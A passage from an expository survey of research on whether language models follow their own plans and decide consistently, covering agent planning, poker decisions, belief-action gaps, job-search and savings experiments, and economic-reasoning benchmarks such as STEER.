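Oota and colleagues also built a separate program for each planning mode to control the order of the work. For example, when the model declares a hierarchical plan, the program gives it the subgoals one by one. This works like the binding contract in the two-stage gamble, since the model no longer decides whether to follow the structure it chose. The table shows the results for DeepSeek.

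| Tasks | Plans kept when given as text | Success with the plan as text | Success with the declared mode enforced | Success with the best single mode for all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 27% | 48% | 72% | 92% |
| Mind2Web | 45% | 4% | 5% | 6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 25% | 36% | 42% | 44% |
| WebArena | 68% | 47% | 46% | 58% |

The fairest measure of enforcing a declared plan is the increase from 48 to 72 per cent. Enforcement raised the success rate in ten of the twelve combinations of model and task collection, and lowered it slightly in the other two. The researchers emphasise the larger increase on ALFWorld, from 48 to 92 per cent, which compares DeepSeek's own choice of mode with search, the mode they found to be best by running all four. The comparison also favours search because search makes about three attempts at each task. When the ordinary loop also had three attempts,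 search still did better on ALFWorld, by 12 to 38 percentage points depending on the model.

This does not prove that the agents had been failing because they abandoned their plans. The special programs also divide up the work, and some replan, which could help even an agent that had kept its original plan. The models' choice of mode was no better suited to the task than a random choice with the same overall frequencies. The quality of a plan, as rated by another model, was also only weakly related to whether the task succeeded. An agent may therefore be better off dropping a poor plan, in which case a program that enforces the plan would do harm.

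### How reading the answer wrongly creates a mismatch

Both of these comparisons require identifying what the model said it would do. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, Wang (2026) tested how much the method of identifying it matters. He had models play Texas Hold'em poker and compared the decision in their written reasoning with the move they then made. One method took the last phrase in the reasoning that stated a decision, such as "should raise". The other had the model write its decision on a separate line, marked DECISION, just before making the move.

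| Model | Mismatches, searching the text | Mismatches, reading the marked line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26.4% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 22.0% | 1.8% |

The phrase search did so badly because models mention moves that they then reject. A model might write that it could raise but that calling is safer, or settle on a raise and then explain when a fold would have been better, so the last phrase in the text is often not the decision. The search also found no decision in 49 per cent of Haiku's answers and 24 per cent of Flash-Lite's. The confidence intervals suggest that Haiku's figure for the marked line comes from about 2,000 decisions and its figure for the phrase search from only about 200, so the two methods probably did not read exactly the same answers. Even so, a difference this large is very unlikely to come from the sample alone.

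The models in the announcement study gave their planned, announced and final actions as separate, explicit answers, so nobody had to extract them from an argument. The high rates of broken announcements are therefore unlikely to result from misread answers, though the free-text part of the plans would need careful reading.

The results on written plans are much more vulnerable to scoring errors. A program has to decide whether "look around and identify the location of a pillow" matches "go to armchair 1", and a plan counts as kept only if the program recognises every step. If an agent carries out all five steps of its plan and the program recognises each one with probability 0.9, the plan will count as kept only 59 per cent of the time. A chance match can also hide a missing step. Wang's remedy would work here too. The agent could number its steps, write the current step's number beside each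 action, and mark and explain any change to the plan.

Wang's low figures show that models can carry out an immediate decision, which is a precondition for any test of longer plans, but they are not evidence that models keep plans in general. No new cards appear between the marked line and the move, so a mismatch cannot be a justified revision. For the same reason, though, the model has hardly any opportunity to change its decision, and it may simply copy a word it has just written.

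#### Departing from a stated rule

In a second experiment in the same study, the model had to write its estimated chance of winning and its pot odds, which are the cost of staying in divided by the pot including that cost. It then restated a rule from the prompt and gave its decision. The rule was to fold if the chance of winning was below the pot odds, raise if it was more than 0.05 above them, and otherwise call.

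In one case, Haiku estimated a 0.42 chance of winning and pot odds of 0.167. The rule requires a raise because 0.42 is greater than 0.217, but the model called, on the grounds that its hand was marginal. Haiku departed from the rule in 11 per cent of its fully readable decisions, and all but one of the 218 departures erred towards caution. Random arithmetic mistakes would have gone both ways. When Wang told the model to apply the rule mechanically, departures fell from 13.9 to 6.8 per cent of decisions. The reasoning model DeepSeek-Reasoner departed from the rule in only 3 per cent of decisions.

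Haiku's departure from the rule may not show time inconsistency, because the rule came from the prompt. The rule works as a plan in that it covers every hand, and Haiku received no new information between restating it and deciding. But the rule ignores the number of opponents and the earlier betting, so a good player would not raise with every hand that meets it. Haiku may have weighed the hand independently instead of applying a rule it had not generated. To test time consistency, the experimenter would have the model write its own rule for a set of hands and then deal it those hands.

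### Beliefs that do not match actions

Related studies compare actions with beliefs. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, asked seven models, all now well out of date, to estimate the probabilities of future events. They then showed the models the market's odds on those events and told them to bet according to their beliefs. If a model gives an event a 60 per cent chance and the market implies 40 per cent, it should bet that the event will happen. No model bet on the side implied by its own estimate more than 79 per cent of the time, and some bet on the opposite side in most cases.

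The models could reasonably have revised their beliefs after seeing the market's odds, which were new information, but it seems more likely that they based their bets on something other than the probabilities they had stated. A model that moved part of the way from 60 per cent towards the market's 40 would still be above 40, and should still bet on the event. A model that accepted the market's figure entirely would have no reason to prefer either side, so its bets might look random. Instead, each model bet in the same direction 85 to 90 per cent of the time under two different instructions about what to maximise.

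The same study shows why it may be difficult to judge whether a model's revision is justified. The researchers asked models for the probability that a patient had diabetes, then gave them more of the patient's measurements and asked again. The models' earlier answers implied, by Bayes' rule, what the new probability should be, but their new answers differed from it by up to 30 percentage points on average. A model can therefore have a good reason to revise its plan and still revise it by the wrong amount. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, another 2026 paper, distinguishes this kind of inconsistency from insincerity, arguing that a decision-maker can sincerely hold beliefs that break the laws of probability.

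In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimated a model's beliefs from its internal activity. They had gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, move through a grid to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. They defined the belief-action gap as the value of the best action minus the value of the action the model takes, with both values based on what the model seems to believe. For example, if those beliefs make going right worth 1.4 on average and going up worth 1, the gap is 0.4 when the model goes up. The average gap was 0.47 when the researchers forced an immediate answer and 0.27 after the model had reasoned. In three examples, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and walked into it anyway.

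The averages depend on rough estimates. The researchers inferred each position's value to the model from the moves it made. These estimates predicted only 29 per cent of new moves before reasoning and 45 per cent after, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing among four directions.

Their record of how decisions form is more useful for tests of planning. They interrupted the model at many points in its reasoning and made it choose a direction. It changed its preferred direction six times on average before settling, typically about halfway through its reasoning, although it received no new information. A plan elicited with little or no reasoning may therefore record a preference that the model would have dropped a few hundred words later. If the model can then reason at length before its final choice, the two answers may differ only because the amount of reasoning did. The planning prompt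 and the final prompt should allow the same amount of reasoning.

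## Job search and saving, where the best rule can be computed

A model can follow every plan it makes and still plan badly. In some multi-stage problems, such as job search and saving for retirement, researchers can calculate the best choice at every decision node and compare a model's choices with it, even if the model never stated a plan. Both problems have a single decision-maker, so unlike the centipede game, they don't require predicting an opponent's moves.

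### Three offers

Suppose a seller will receive at most three offers, each equally likely to be any amount between 0 and 100. She must accept or reject each one when it arrives, and she can't return to an offer she has rejected. She wants as much money as possible on average.

Backward induction starts with the third offer. It is the last, so she should accept it whatever it is, and it will average 50. Rejecting the second offer is therefore worth 50, so she should accept that offer only if it is above 50. This happens half the time, and the offers she accepts then average 75. Reaching the second offer is worth 0.5 × 75 + 0.5 × 50 = 62.5, so she should accept a first offer only above 62.5. The whole problem is worth 0.375 × 81.25 + 0.625 × 62.5, or about 69.5.

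A seller who assumes she will have to take the next offer, whatever it is, compares the first one with 50, so she accepts a 55 that she should reject. This mistake lowers her average earnings only from 69.5 to 68.75. An experimenter would need thousands of runs to detect it from her earnings, but can see it directly from the lowest first offer she accepts.

In *Learning in the Repeated Secretary Problem* (Goldstein, Suri and colleagues, 2017), people searched repeatedly through values drawn from the same distribution. After only a few games, their thresholds were surprisingly close to the best ones. They may have learned these thresholds from experience, without reasoning backward.

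### A search with no last day

In 1970 the economist John McCall published a model of job search with no fixed end. Each day an unemployed worker is offered a job at a daily wage w. If she accepts, she earns w every day from then on. If she rejects it, she gets a benefit b today and a new offer tomorrow. *What Do LLMs Want?*, a Federal Reserve working paper by Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), adds a probability p that everything ends on any given day. If δ is the worker's daily discount factor, money due tomorrow has a weight of d = δ(1 − p), because it is both delayed and uncertain.

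Accepting is worth w + dw + d²w and so on, which adds up to w/(1 − d). Rejecting is worth b plus d times the average value of facing a new offer. The wage at which the two are equal is her reservation wage, R. Setting them equal and rearranging gives

R = b + d/(1 − d) × E[max(w − R, 0)].

The last term is the average amount by which an offer exceeds R, counting any offer below R as zero. If the benefit is 20 and offers are again spread evenly between 0 and 100, this average is (100 − R)²/200. With d at 0.9, the solution is R = 67.5, since 20 + 9 × 32.5²/200 = 67.5.

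Backward induction needs a last stage, and this problem has none, but we can assume a last day and keep moving it further away. In the example, a worker with one day left should accept any wage above 20. With two days left her threshold is 35, with three it is 43 and with four it is 48. The thresholds rise towards 67.5, and eventually an extra day makes almost no difference. Rawat and Rust (2026) describe the general method in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which is to apply Bellman's equation repeatedly. The equation sets the value of a situation equal to the highest achievable sum of today's reward and the discounted value of what follows. From any starting guess, the results converge on a single solution.

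The threshold stays the same from day to day because a worker who rejects an offer faces the same problem the next day, with the same benefit, range of offers and risk of ending. She would have a reason to change her threshold if her benefit were about to run out, or if she were learning that offers are worse than she had thought.

### Language models as job seekers

Cook and colleagues put eight open-weight models in the worker's position. All are now old and have 7 to 27 billion parameters. The researchers prompted each model with the benefit, the mean and spread of the offers, the daily chance of dying and the current offer, and told it to maximise its lifetime income and answer yes or no. They varied the current offer to find the wage at which each model began to accept.

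Many models immediately recognised McCall's problem, so the researchers wrote two disguised versions in which the model was selling a good or a financial instrument. They credited a model with a reservation wage only if two acceptance rates, one below a threshold and one above it, described its answers better than a single rate. The model also had to accept more often above the threshold and err less than half the time on each side of it.

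The next table shows how many reservation wages they analysed for each model and how many of these yielded a discount factor. The last three columns show how much the reservation wage, typically about 200, changed when each quantity rose by one standard deviation.

| Model | Reservation wages | Discount factors | Higher benefit | Higher average offer | Higher risk of ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
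| Gemma 3 | 1,080 | 874 | +26.1 | +29.5 | −0.3 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 1,044 | 626 | +29.2 | +26.6 | +0.2 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1,030 | 736 | +32.8 | +24.3 | +1.1 |
| Phi 4 | 1,029 | 700 | +11.3 | +41.7 | −0.4 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 758 | 324 | +4.2 | +47.2 | −1.0 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 618 | 273 | +3.8 | +48.5 | +0.5 |
| OLMo 2 | 226 | 186 | +16.5 | +38.1 | +5.6 |
| Mistral v0.3 | 134 | Almost none | −4.8 | +40.4 | +1.6 |

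Larger models mostly did better, although the two versions of Phi 4 trained to reason did worse than the ordinary one. Mistral v0.3, the smallest, accepted almost any offer. When a reservation wage matched no discount factor, it was often because the wage was below the benefit. No amount of impatience can justify accepting such a wage, because the worker would have less income every day, starting today.

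The discount factors averaged between about 0.2 and 0.8, typically with a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.3 even for the same model and prompt. With a daily factor of 0.8, a payment due in a month is worth about 0.1 per cent of its amount. The job prompt had told the models to maximise lifetime income, which means using a δ of 1 and allowing only for the risk of dying. The estimates therefore measure how far the models departed from that instruction. In the example with a benefit of 20 and a daily risk of 1 per cent, the best threshold is 88. A δ of 0.8 lowers it to 56, and a δ of 0.2 lowers it to 27.

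The models hardly responded to the risk of ending, and the only clear change in the table, OLMo 2's, was in the wrong direction. In the example, when the daily risk rises from 1 to 10 per cent, a worker with a δ of 1 should lower her threshold from 88 to 67.5, but a worker with a δ of 0.5 should lower hers only from 38.5 to 36.5. A weak response therefore does not rule out real impatience.

The disguised prompts provide stronger evidence against a fixed level of patience. At average values of the other quantities, the regression gives Mistral Small 3.1 a discount factor of about 0.18 when it is selling the financial instrument and 0.64 when it is looking for a job. Phi 4's discount factors are 0.58 and 0.20, so the wording alone reverses which model looks more patient. Cook and colleagues suggest that knowledge of McCall's model may raise or lower a language model's underlying patience. The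 words "worker" and "unemployment" could also affect the answers directly.

#### Why steering worked less well

The same researchers had models play the dictator game, in which one player decides how to split a pot of money and the other must accept the split. They tried to change the models' behaviour in both this game and job search by assigning personas. The persona explained about 65 per cent of the variation in Gemma 3's offers in the dictator game, but only about 1 per cent of the variation in its job search answers. For the other models, the persona explained little of the variation in either task.

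They also used control vectors. To make one, researchers compare a model's internal activity on pairs of prompts that differ in a few words, such as "rationally optimizing" and "fair and equitable". They then add the difference to the model's activity while it answers. In the dictator game, the vectors moved offers towards an equal split or towards zero. In job search, vectors for patience and for risk tolerance gave inconsistent results. They moved Phi 4's estimated discount factor over a wide range, up to about 0.85, but did not move Gemma 3's at any strength.

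Cook and colleagues suspect that the task's complexity is partly responsible, and that a model may represent patience too diffusely for one vector to capture. Patience also affects the answer less directly than fairness does. Someone who comes to care more about fairness can simply offer more, but someone who becomes more patient has to work out what that means for her reservation wage, given the benefit, the offers and the risk. If a model chooses its threshold without this calculation, making it more patient may not change the threshold.

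### Advice for a whole lifetime

Saving for retirement is a longer problem of the same kind. In a life-cycle model, a person decides each year how much to spend and how much to save, and economists solve the model by working backward from the oldest possible age. *STEER-ME* (2025), a test of economic reasoning for language models, includes the condition that the best plan must meet:

u′(cₜ) = δ(1 + r) × u′(cₜ₊₁).

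Here c is spending, r is the interest rate, and u′ is the extra satisfaction from spending one more dollar. When the condition holds, she can't gain by moving a dollar between this year and the next. Because an extra dollar adds less satisfaction when she is spending a lot, she should keep her spending fairly even, saving when her income is high and using her savings when it is low.

Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, compared this kind of plan with advice from OpenAI's GPT-5.2. They had about 1,000 American adults write prompts asking for advice on spending and investing, then simulated 1,000 lives from age 22 to at most 90. For each simulated person and year, a program took a prompt written by someone of similar age, income and employment status and replaced any figures in it with the simulated person's own. GPT-5.2 answered the prompt, a smaller model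 turned the advice into dollar amounts, and the program drew the year's pay, job changes and investment returns.

The advice was broadly sound. Nearly all the simulated people who followed it had more than $10,000 saved by age 30, while over a fifth of the real respondents in every age group had less than that. The details were further from the theory, because recommended spending followed income closely. When a simulated person lost a job and about half of her income, recommended spending fell by a similar percentage. In the life-cycle model, spending barely falls because people use their savings to make up for the lost income.

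Much of the advice also clustered at familiar figures. Of the recommended saving rates, 31 per cent were multiples of 10 per cent. In retirement, over 98 per cent of the recommended withdrawals were at or below 4 per cent of savings, which matches a well-known rule of thumb among financial advisers. Almost nobody in the life-cycle model withdraws so little. Part of the difference may be that people in the model know they will die by 90, whereas an adviser has to allow for a client who lives longer.

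Choukhmane and colleagues then looked for the preferences that would best explain the advice. They estimated a yearly discount factor of 1.034, which means satisfaction matters more the later it comes. A person with this factor would give satisfaction 40 years away nearly four times the weight of the same satisfaction today. The estimates were similar for Google's Gemini 3 Flash, at 1.054, and the more recent GPT-5.6 Terra, at 1.032.

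The researchers offer two other explanations. The advice may allow for money left to heirs, although few respondents mentioned this. It may also set a high target because people tend to save less than an adviser tells them to, in which case the 1.034 reflects an adjustment for that tendency and does not measure patience.

The estimate fell to 0.990 with a more structured prompt, which described the person's finances in full, stated assumptions about taxes and returns, and instructed the model to act as a professional adviser trained in life-cycle planning. Spending became smoother and round numbers less common. Adding only the financial details to the respondents' own prompts hardly changed the advice, so missing information does not seem to have been the main problem. The model could apparently give advice closer to the theory, but it didn't do so when asked ordinary questions.

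Taken literally, the job-search results imply that language models care almost nothing about next month, while the saving results imply that models care more about old age than about today. The models and tasks differ, but a gap this large suggests that at least one of the estimates reflects something other than patience. As with the estimates from paired money choices, the results seem to depend heavily on the method of measurement.

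### Several explanations for one threshold

Economists call this an identification problem. Rawat and Rust explain that several sets of preferences can account for the same sequence of choices. *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025) cites a 1994 proof by Rust that choices do not reveal the discount factor unless the researcher makes further assumptions.

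In McCall's model, the reservation wage depends on the discount factor δ and the daily risk p only through δ(1 − p). A worker with a δ of 0.71 who believes that the risk is 1 per cent therefore behaves exactly like one with a δ of 1 who believes that it is about 30 per cent. Cook and colleagues could calculate δ only by assuming that the language models believed the stated risk.

Rules of thumb and poor calculation can also produce the same choices. Suppose the benefit is 20, offers are spread evenly between 0 and 100, and the stated daily risk is 1 per cent. Four different workers would each use a threshold of about 50 but would respond differently if the prompt changed.

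| How the worker chooses | Original threshold | Benefit raised to 40 | Stated risk raised to 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the best rule | 88 | 90 | 57 |
| Is impatient, with a δ of 0.71 | 50 | 60 | 42 |
| Is patient, but believes the risk is 29% whatever the prompt says | 50 | 60 | 50 |
| Accepts anything above the average offer | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Is patient, but assumes she must take the next offer | 50 | 50 | 44 |

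Gemma 3 and the two Mistral Small models look most like the worker with a fixed belief about the risk, since they responded to the benefit and not to the risk. A rule that combined the benefit with the average offer would fit their responses equally well. Phi 4 Reasoning Plus is closer to the worker who accepts anything above the average. These comparisons are only suggestive, because an impatient worker would also respond very little to a small change in risk.

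*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) tries to separate some of these causes statistically, using games about shared resources. Its model has some parameters for what an agent values and others for how it decides, including its discount factor and how often it considers only the next step, repeats its last action or chooses at random. Estimating these together predicted new choices better than assuming perfect planning did. But an agent with a discount factor of zero makes the same choices as one that considers only the next step, so the method still needs tasks in which the causes lead to different behaviour.

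### Prompts that would separate the explanations

The changes in the table are a good place to start because they only require replacing the numbers in an existing prompt. A few more questions would test each explanation directly.

To check the model's beliefs, an experimenter can ask how likely the next offer is to beat the current one and how long the search would last on average if the worker rejected every offer. With a daily risk of 1 per cent, the second answer should be about 100 days. To check its calculation, the experimenter can state in the prompt that rejecting the offer is worth as much as a permanent wage of 88, so that the model only has to compare two numbers. If its threshold then rises from 50 to 88, the model was failing at the calculation. If it still accepts a wage of 60, the cause is more likely to be a preference, a rule of thumb or a habit of answering yes. In the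 job-search prompts, "yes" always meant accepting, so a habit of agreeing would look like impatience. Asking "Do you reject this offer?" in half of the calls would reveal such a habit.

Rules of thumb are easiest to detect where they give bad results. A model that recommends withdrawing 4 per cent at age 66 may have a good reason. If it gives the same advice to an 88-year-old client with no heirs who wants to spend her savings, it is probably repeating a rule of thumb. The experimenter can also tell the model that the client will follow its advice exactly, which removes the reason to set a target higher than she needs.

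A model's written reasoning may show where its rule came from. In *LatentGym* (2026), an agent looking for the highest value in a series recalled the advice to skip the first 37 per cent of candidates. That rule is for a searcher who can only compare each candidate with earlier ones. The agent had seen actual values in eight earlier rounds, and it then questioned whether the rule applied. But a model can use a rule without mentioning it, so changing the numbers in the problem is the better test.

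A prompt change can improve the results without confirming the explanation behind it. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) studied agents that kept searching for information after judging their results useless, and tested possible reasons one prompt change at a time. Telling the agents that they could answer without evidence made one model, Qwen3-8B, stop earlier regardless of what it had found. In job search, praising patience in the prompt might raise every threshold by 30 without making the model any more sensitive to the benefit or the risk.

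McCall's problem also allows a simple test of time consistency, which neither study ran. The experimenter asks the model in advance for the lowest wage it would accept on day 10, then tells it in a fresh call that day 10 has come and offers it various wages. Nothing relevant has changed, so the two thresholds should match apart from noise. Present bias would make little difference, because a job pays a little every day. In the example with a daily risk of 1 per cent, a worker who gives all later days only 0.7 of today's weight, and expects to follow the best rule from tomorrow, would accept 88.0 today instead of 88.3. A large mismatch would therefore suggest that the model had calculated differently, or used a different rule, on the two occasions.

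## Exam questions on backward induction

Many of the models in the job-search study recognised McCall's problem yet accepted wages far below the best threshold. Researchers can test whether a model can do this kind of calculation at all by setting it exam questions with one right answer. *STEER* (Raman, Lundy and colleagues, 2024) does this for much of the textbook theory of rational choice, including backward induction.

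The paper divides economic rationality into 64 "elements", which range from addition to choosing the right kind of auction. Several concern choices at different times or stages, and the table summarises the paper's examples for four of these.

| Element | Example question | What the answer requires |
|---|---|---|
| Backward induction | Which option should a player take at the last stage of a three-round game? | Comparing 6 with 3 |
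| Subgame-perfect equilibrium | Should a player accept 30 out of 100 if refusing leaves both players with nothing? | Comparing 30 with 0 |
| Sequential equilibrium | Could a strong and a weak visitor both buy a costly drink to impress their host? | Working out what the host would believe |
| Avoidance of time inconsistency | Someone took $10 today over $20 tomorrow. Which should she take, $10 in 15 days or $20 in 16? | Repeating the earlier ranking |

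Despite its name, the last element tests stationarity and not time consistency, because the example resembles Halevy's questions A and B.

Sequential equilibrium applies Kreps and Wilson's idea of sequential rationality to games where players lack information. In the example, the visitor is equally likely to be strong or weak. The host gains 2 by challenging a weak visitor and loses 1 by challenging a strong one. The visitor gets 4 if left alone and 2 if challenged, and buying the drink reduces this payoff by 1 for a strong visitor and 3 for a weak one. If both types buy the drink, the host learns nothing from the purchase, so he challenges because his expected gain is 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. Both types buying the drink cannot be an equilibrium, because the drink lowers their payoffs without preventing a challenge.

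### Templates, grades and scores

Raman and colleagues wrote questions for 49 of the elements. They gave GPT-4 Turbo a handwritten example with gaps for the numbers and had it write variations set in different domains, such as medicine or job offers. This produced 24,500 multiple-choice questions. Two people checked a tenth of them and judged 98.5 per cent of those valid. Each template has a difficulty grade from 1 to 13, though the researchers admit these are somewhat arbitrary.

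A sample report card for GPT-3.5 Turbo lists backward induction and Nash equilibrium, each in games of two and three rounds. The paper reports no results for sequential equilibrium, which was probably among the 15 elements without questions.

Since the number of options varies, the researchers use normalised accuracy, where 0 means guessing and 1 means a perfect score. They interpret it as the share of the gap between the two that a model has closed. With four options, guessing is right 25 per cent of the time, so a model that is right 55 per cent of the time scores (0.55 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25) = 0.4. (The paper's written formula divides by the accuracy of guessing instead, but then a perfect score on four-option questions would be 3.)

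The researchers also drew a dependency graph that links each element to the simpler skills it requires. One element is the iterated removal of dominated strategies, which means crossing out options that a rational player would never use and repeating this with what is left. Its prerequisites include reading a payoff table and finding the best reply to a given move. If a model does better on an advanced element than on its prerequisites, it may have found another way to the answer. Models did better on Nash equilibrium than on iterated removal, which is one of its prerequisites. The researchers concluded that their equilibrium questions did not adequately represent games that players can solve by iterated removal.

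### A three-round game

The backward induction example has a similar weakness. In the game, Alice goes left or right, and Bob either stops the game or lets it continue. If it continues, Alice chooses between two endings, called "up" and "down" here.

| Alice's first move | Bob's move | Alice's last move | Alice gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Stop | | 4 | 3 |
| Left | Continue | Up | 6 | 2 |
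| Left | Continue | Down | 3 | 6 |
| Right | Stop | | 2 | 5 |
| Right | Continue | Up | 5 | 4 |
| Right | Continue | Down | 1 | 7 |

At the last stage, Alice goes up on either side, since 6 is more than 3 and 5 is more than 1. Bob would therefore get 2 by continuing on the left and 4 by continuing on the right, so he stops in both cases. Alice gets 4 by going left and 2 by going right, so she should go left.

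The published question is much easier because it places Alice at the last stage on the left and asks for her best move there, so a model only has to choose 6 over 3. Asking for her first move would not help much, because a model that just moved toward the largest payoff in the table would also go left.

Changing one payoff gives a better test. If Alice gets only 1 when Bob stops on the left, the correct choice by backward induction is to go right, where she gets 2. The left still has both the largest payoff and the highest average payoff. A model that goes right has avoided the obvious shortcuts of choosing by either one, although a single correct answer could still be a lucky guess.

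### The scores from 2024

The researchers tested 14 models, all long out of date. The best model, GPT-4 Turbo, scored three quarters of the way from guessing to perfect on basic skills and about halfway at grades 3 and 4. From grade 9 upwards, it did no better than guessing. It scored −0.121 on finding the best reply to a known move, which is a single step of backward induction. The paper does not give separate figures for backward induction.

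The averages across the whole test deserve little weight. GPT-4 Turbo answered 64 per cent of questions correctly and Llama-2 70b answered 42 per cent, but their normalised scores were almost the same, at 0.33 and 0.29. Differences in the number of answer options are unlikely to explain this mismatch.

One type of question closely resembles the two-stage gamble. The model chooses between $30 for certain and an 80 per cent chance of $45, then between a 25 per cent chance of $30 and a 20 per cent chance of $45. Expected utility theory requires the same ranking both times. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.079 on such questions when it answered directly and 0.508 when it explained its reasoning. This gap is another reason to let a model reason as much when it chooses as when it plans.

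No newer scores for the backward induction questions appear to have been published. *STEER-ME*, the 2025 successor, tested 27 models on 58 elements of microeconomics, but only on problems without strategic opponents, such as supply and demand. It found that the models had trouble applying their economic reasoning to other question types, answer formats and wordings.

### Writing down the game and solving it

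A model can get an exam question wrong because it misread the game or because it made a mistake in solving it. *From Natural Language to Extensive-Form Game Representations* (Deng, Wang and Savani, 2025) separated the two tasks by having the model only turn a verbal description into code for a game tree. Gambit, a standard program for analysing games, could then compute the equilibria.

Models had the most difficulty representing what the players don't know. Suppose one player chooses left, centre or right, and the other learns only whether the choice was left. After centre or right, the second player can't tell which of two nodes she is at. Game theorists group such nodes into an information set, and she must make the same choice at every node in it. If the model leaves out this grouping, the tree lets her respond differently to centre and right, and Gambit solves the wrong game.

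Models did this poorly when given only worked examples of the whole translation. Deng and colleagues therefore had them first identify the information sets and then build the full tree. If the code failed to run, the model received the error message and tried again.

The researchers tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o on 18 games, including noughts and crosses and a simplified form of poker. With the full procedure, GPT-4o produced a correct tree for every game in at least one of five attempts. This is a generous standard, since a model that is right half the time has a 97 per cent chance of at least one success in five attempts. Error messages also flag only code that fails to run, so they would not reveal a tree with two payoffs swapped.

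Even so, the result shows that a model can represent a game correctly without solving it. An examiner could test the two tasks separately to locate a mistake. For the three-round game, the examiner could ask for the tree in one prompt, supply the correct tree and ask for Alice's first move in a second, and give only the verbal description and ask for the move in a third. A model that passes the first two and fails the third can do each part but has trouble combining them.

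### Games that reveal the depth of reasoning

A model may also reproduce the answer to a famous game without being able to work it out. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026) presents games designed to make this less likely. The players choose once, at the same time, so there is no last stage to reason back from. But like backward induction, the games require a chain of best replies, each building on the one before.

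The games are based on a theory called level-k reasoning. A level-0 player does not think about her opponent. A level-1 player chooses the best reply to level 0, a level-2 player the best reply to level 1, and so on. In many games, different levels lead to the same action, so an observer cannot tell them apart. Suppose two people each claim some of ten items and get nothing if they claim more than ten between them. If level 0 claims six, level 1 claims the remaining four, and level 2 claims six, the same as level 0.

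Zhang and Sarkar therefore require a different action at each level they test. In one game, each player names a number from 50 to 70 and scores that many points. Naming exactly 2 less than the opponent earns another 24 points, and naming exactly 1 less earns another 8. A level-0 player names 70, a level-1 player names 68, a level-2 player names 66, and so on down to 50 at level 10.

A model could get these answers by subtracting 2 each time. To prevent this, the researchers also designed a game in which five players in a ring choose numbers from 1 to 20. Each player scores her number, plus 10 points if it is exactly 3 below her left-hand neighbour's number and 3 points if it is exactly 7 above her right-hand neighbour's. The choices at levels 0 to 9 are 20, 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16 and 13, so a model that kept subtracting 3 would first go wrong at level 4.

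The researchers tested four recent models against opponents at levels 0 to 9. Either the prompt described how deeply the opponent reasoned, or the model had to infer this from 30 of the opponent's past moves. The table shows the percentage of correct answers in each condition. For the second condition, it includes only the results with the least noisy past moves.

| Model | 50–70 game | All-pay auction | Demand game | Ring game |
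|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.0 / 81.0 | 54.0 / 14.0 | 49.0 / 2.0 | 41.1 / 61.1 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 91.0 / 90.5 | 92.5 / 10.0 | 83.5 / 1.0 | 86.0 / 64.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 88.5 / 90.0 | 87.5 / 14.0 | 88.0 / 2.5 | 71.1 / 65.6 |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 89.5 / 80.5 | 91.0 / 18.0 | 86.5 / 0.5 | 86.7 / 55.0 |

When the prompt described the opponent, three of the models were usually right, though Gemma tended to fail when the answer took nine or ten steps. Their actions nearly always matched what they had written about the opponent. Sonnet computed its best replies correctly but stopped one step early at target levels above 4. At those levels, the prompts gave the opponent's level as a number instead of describing its reasoning in words, so Sonnet may have mistaken the opponent's level for its own.

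#### Wrong answers that earn more

Models were much less accurate in two of the games when they had to learn from past moves, but this may be partly due to the scoring. The past moves varied at random, while an answer counted as correct only if it was the best reply to the opponent's intended move.

In the demand game, each player names a number and gets that amount if the two numbers add up to 20 or less. If they add up to more, a player gets 80 per cent of her number if it is the lower one, and otherwise nothing. Against an opponent who intends to name 14, the study marks 13 as correct. But its formula for generating past moves has this opponent name 14 only about half the time, and often 13 or 12. Naming 13 then earns 5.4 on average, while naming 10 or 11 earns about 8.1. A model that allowed for this variation would therefore be marked wrong for choosing a number that earns more.

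The same problem affects an apparent failure to act on a belief. In the 50–70 game, the models recognised the level-9 opponent, which intends to name 52, almost exactly, but then named 70 instead of 50 in 64 of 80 trials. They may have chosen well, because naming 70 earns 70, while naming 50 earns about 68 on average. Naming 50 would earn 74 if the opponent always named 52, but it does so at most about 76 per cent of the time.

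### Knowing the method and using it

An exam question supplies the payoffs and often states that the other player will choose optimally. A model making its own decision has to work out how to value the outcomes, predict what others will do, and recognize that reasoning from the end would help. A correct exam answer shows that the model can reach the solution when these things are settled. If the same model later makes a poor choice in a similar game, inability to do the calculation is a less likely explanation.

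Models do not always apply their knowledge, as GPT-5.2's savings advice and Claude Haiku 4.5's departures from its poker rule suggest. A model that fails the exam may still play well if it has learned good habits or can call a solver.

The changed version of the three-round game, in which Alice gets only 1 if Bob stops on the left, could be used to compare what a model says Alice should do with what it does in her place. In separate calls, an experimenter would ask the model what Alice should do first, have it play Alice for points, ask what it expects Bob to do, and have it choose at the last stage. Suppose the model says that Alice should go right but goes left when playing her. If it expects Bob to continue, its belief about him differs from the one in the exam. If it goes down at the last stage on the left, it may care about the total payoff, which is 9 for going down and 8 for going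 up. But if it expects Bob to stop and would itself go up, it gets each later step of the solution right and doesn't use them to choose Alice's first move. The same question arises over more rounds in the centipede game and the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

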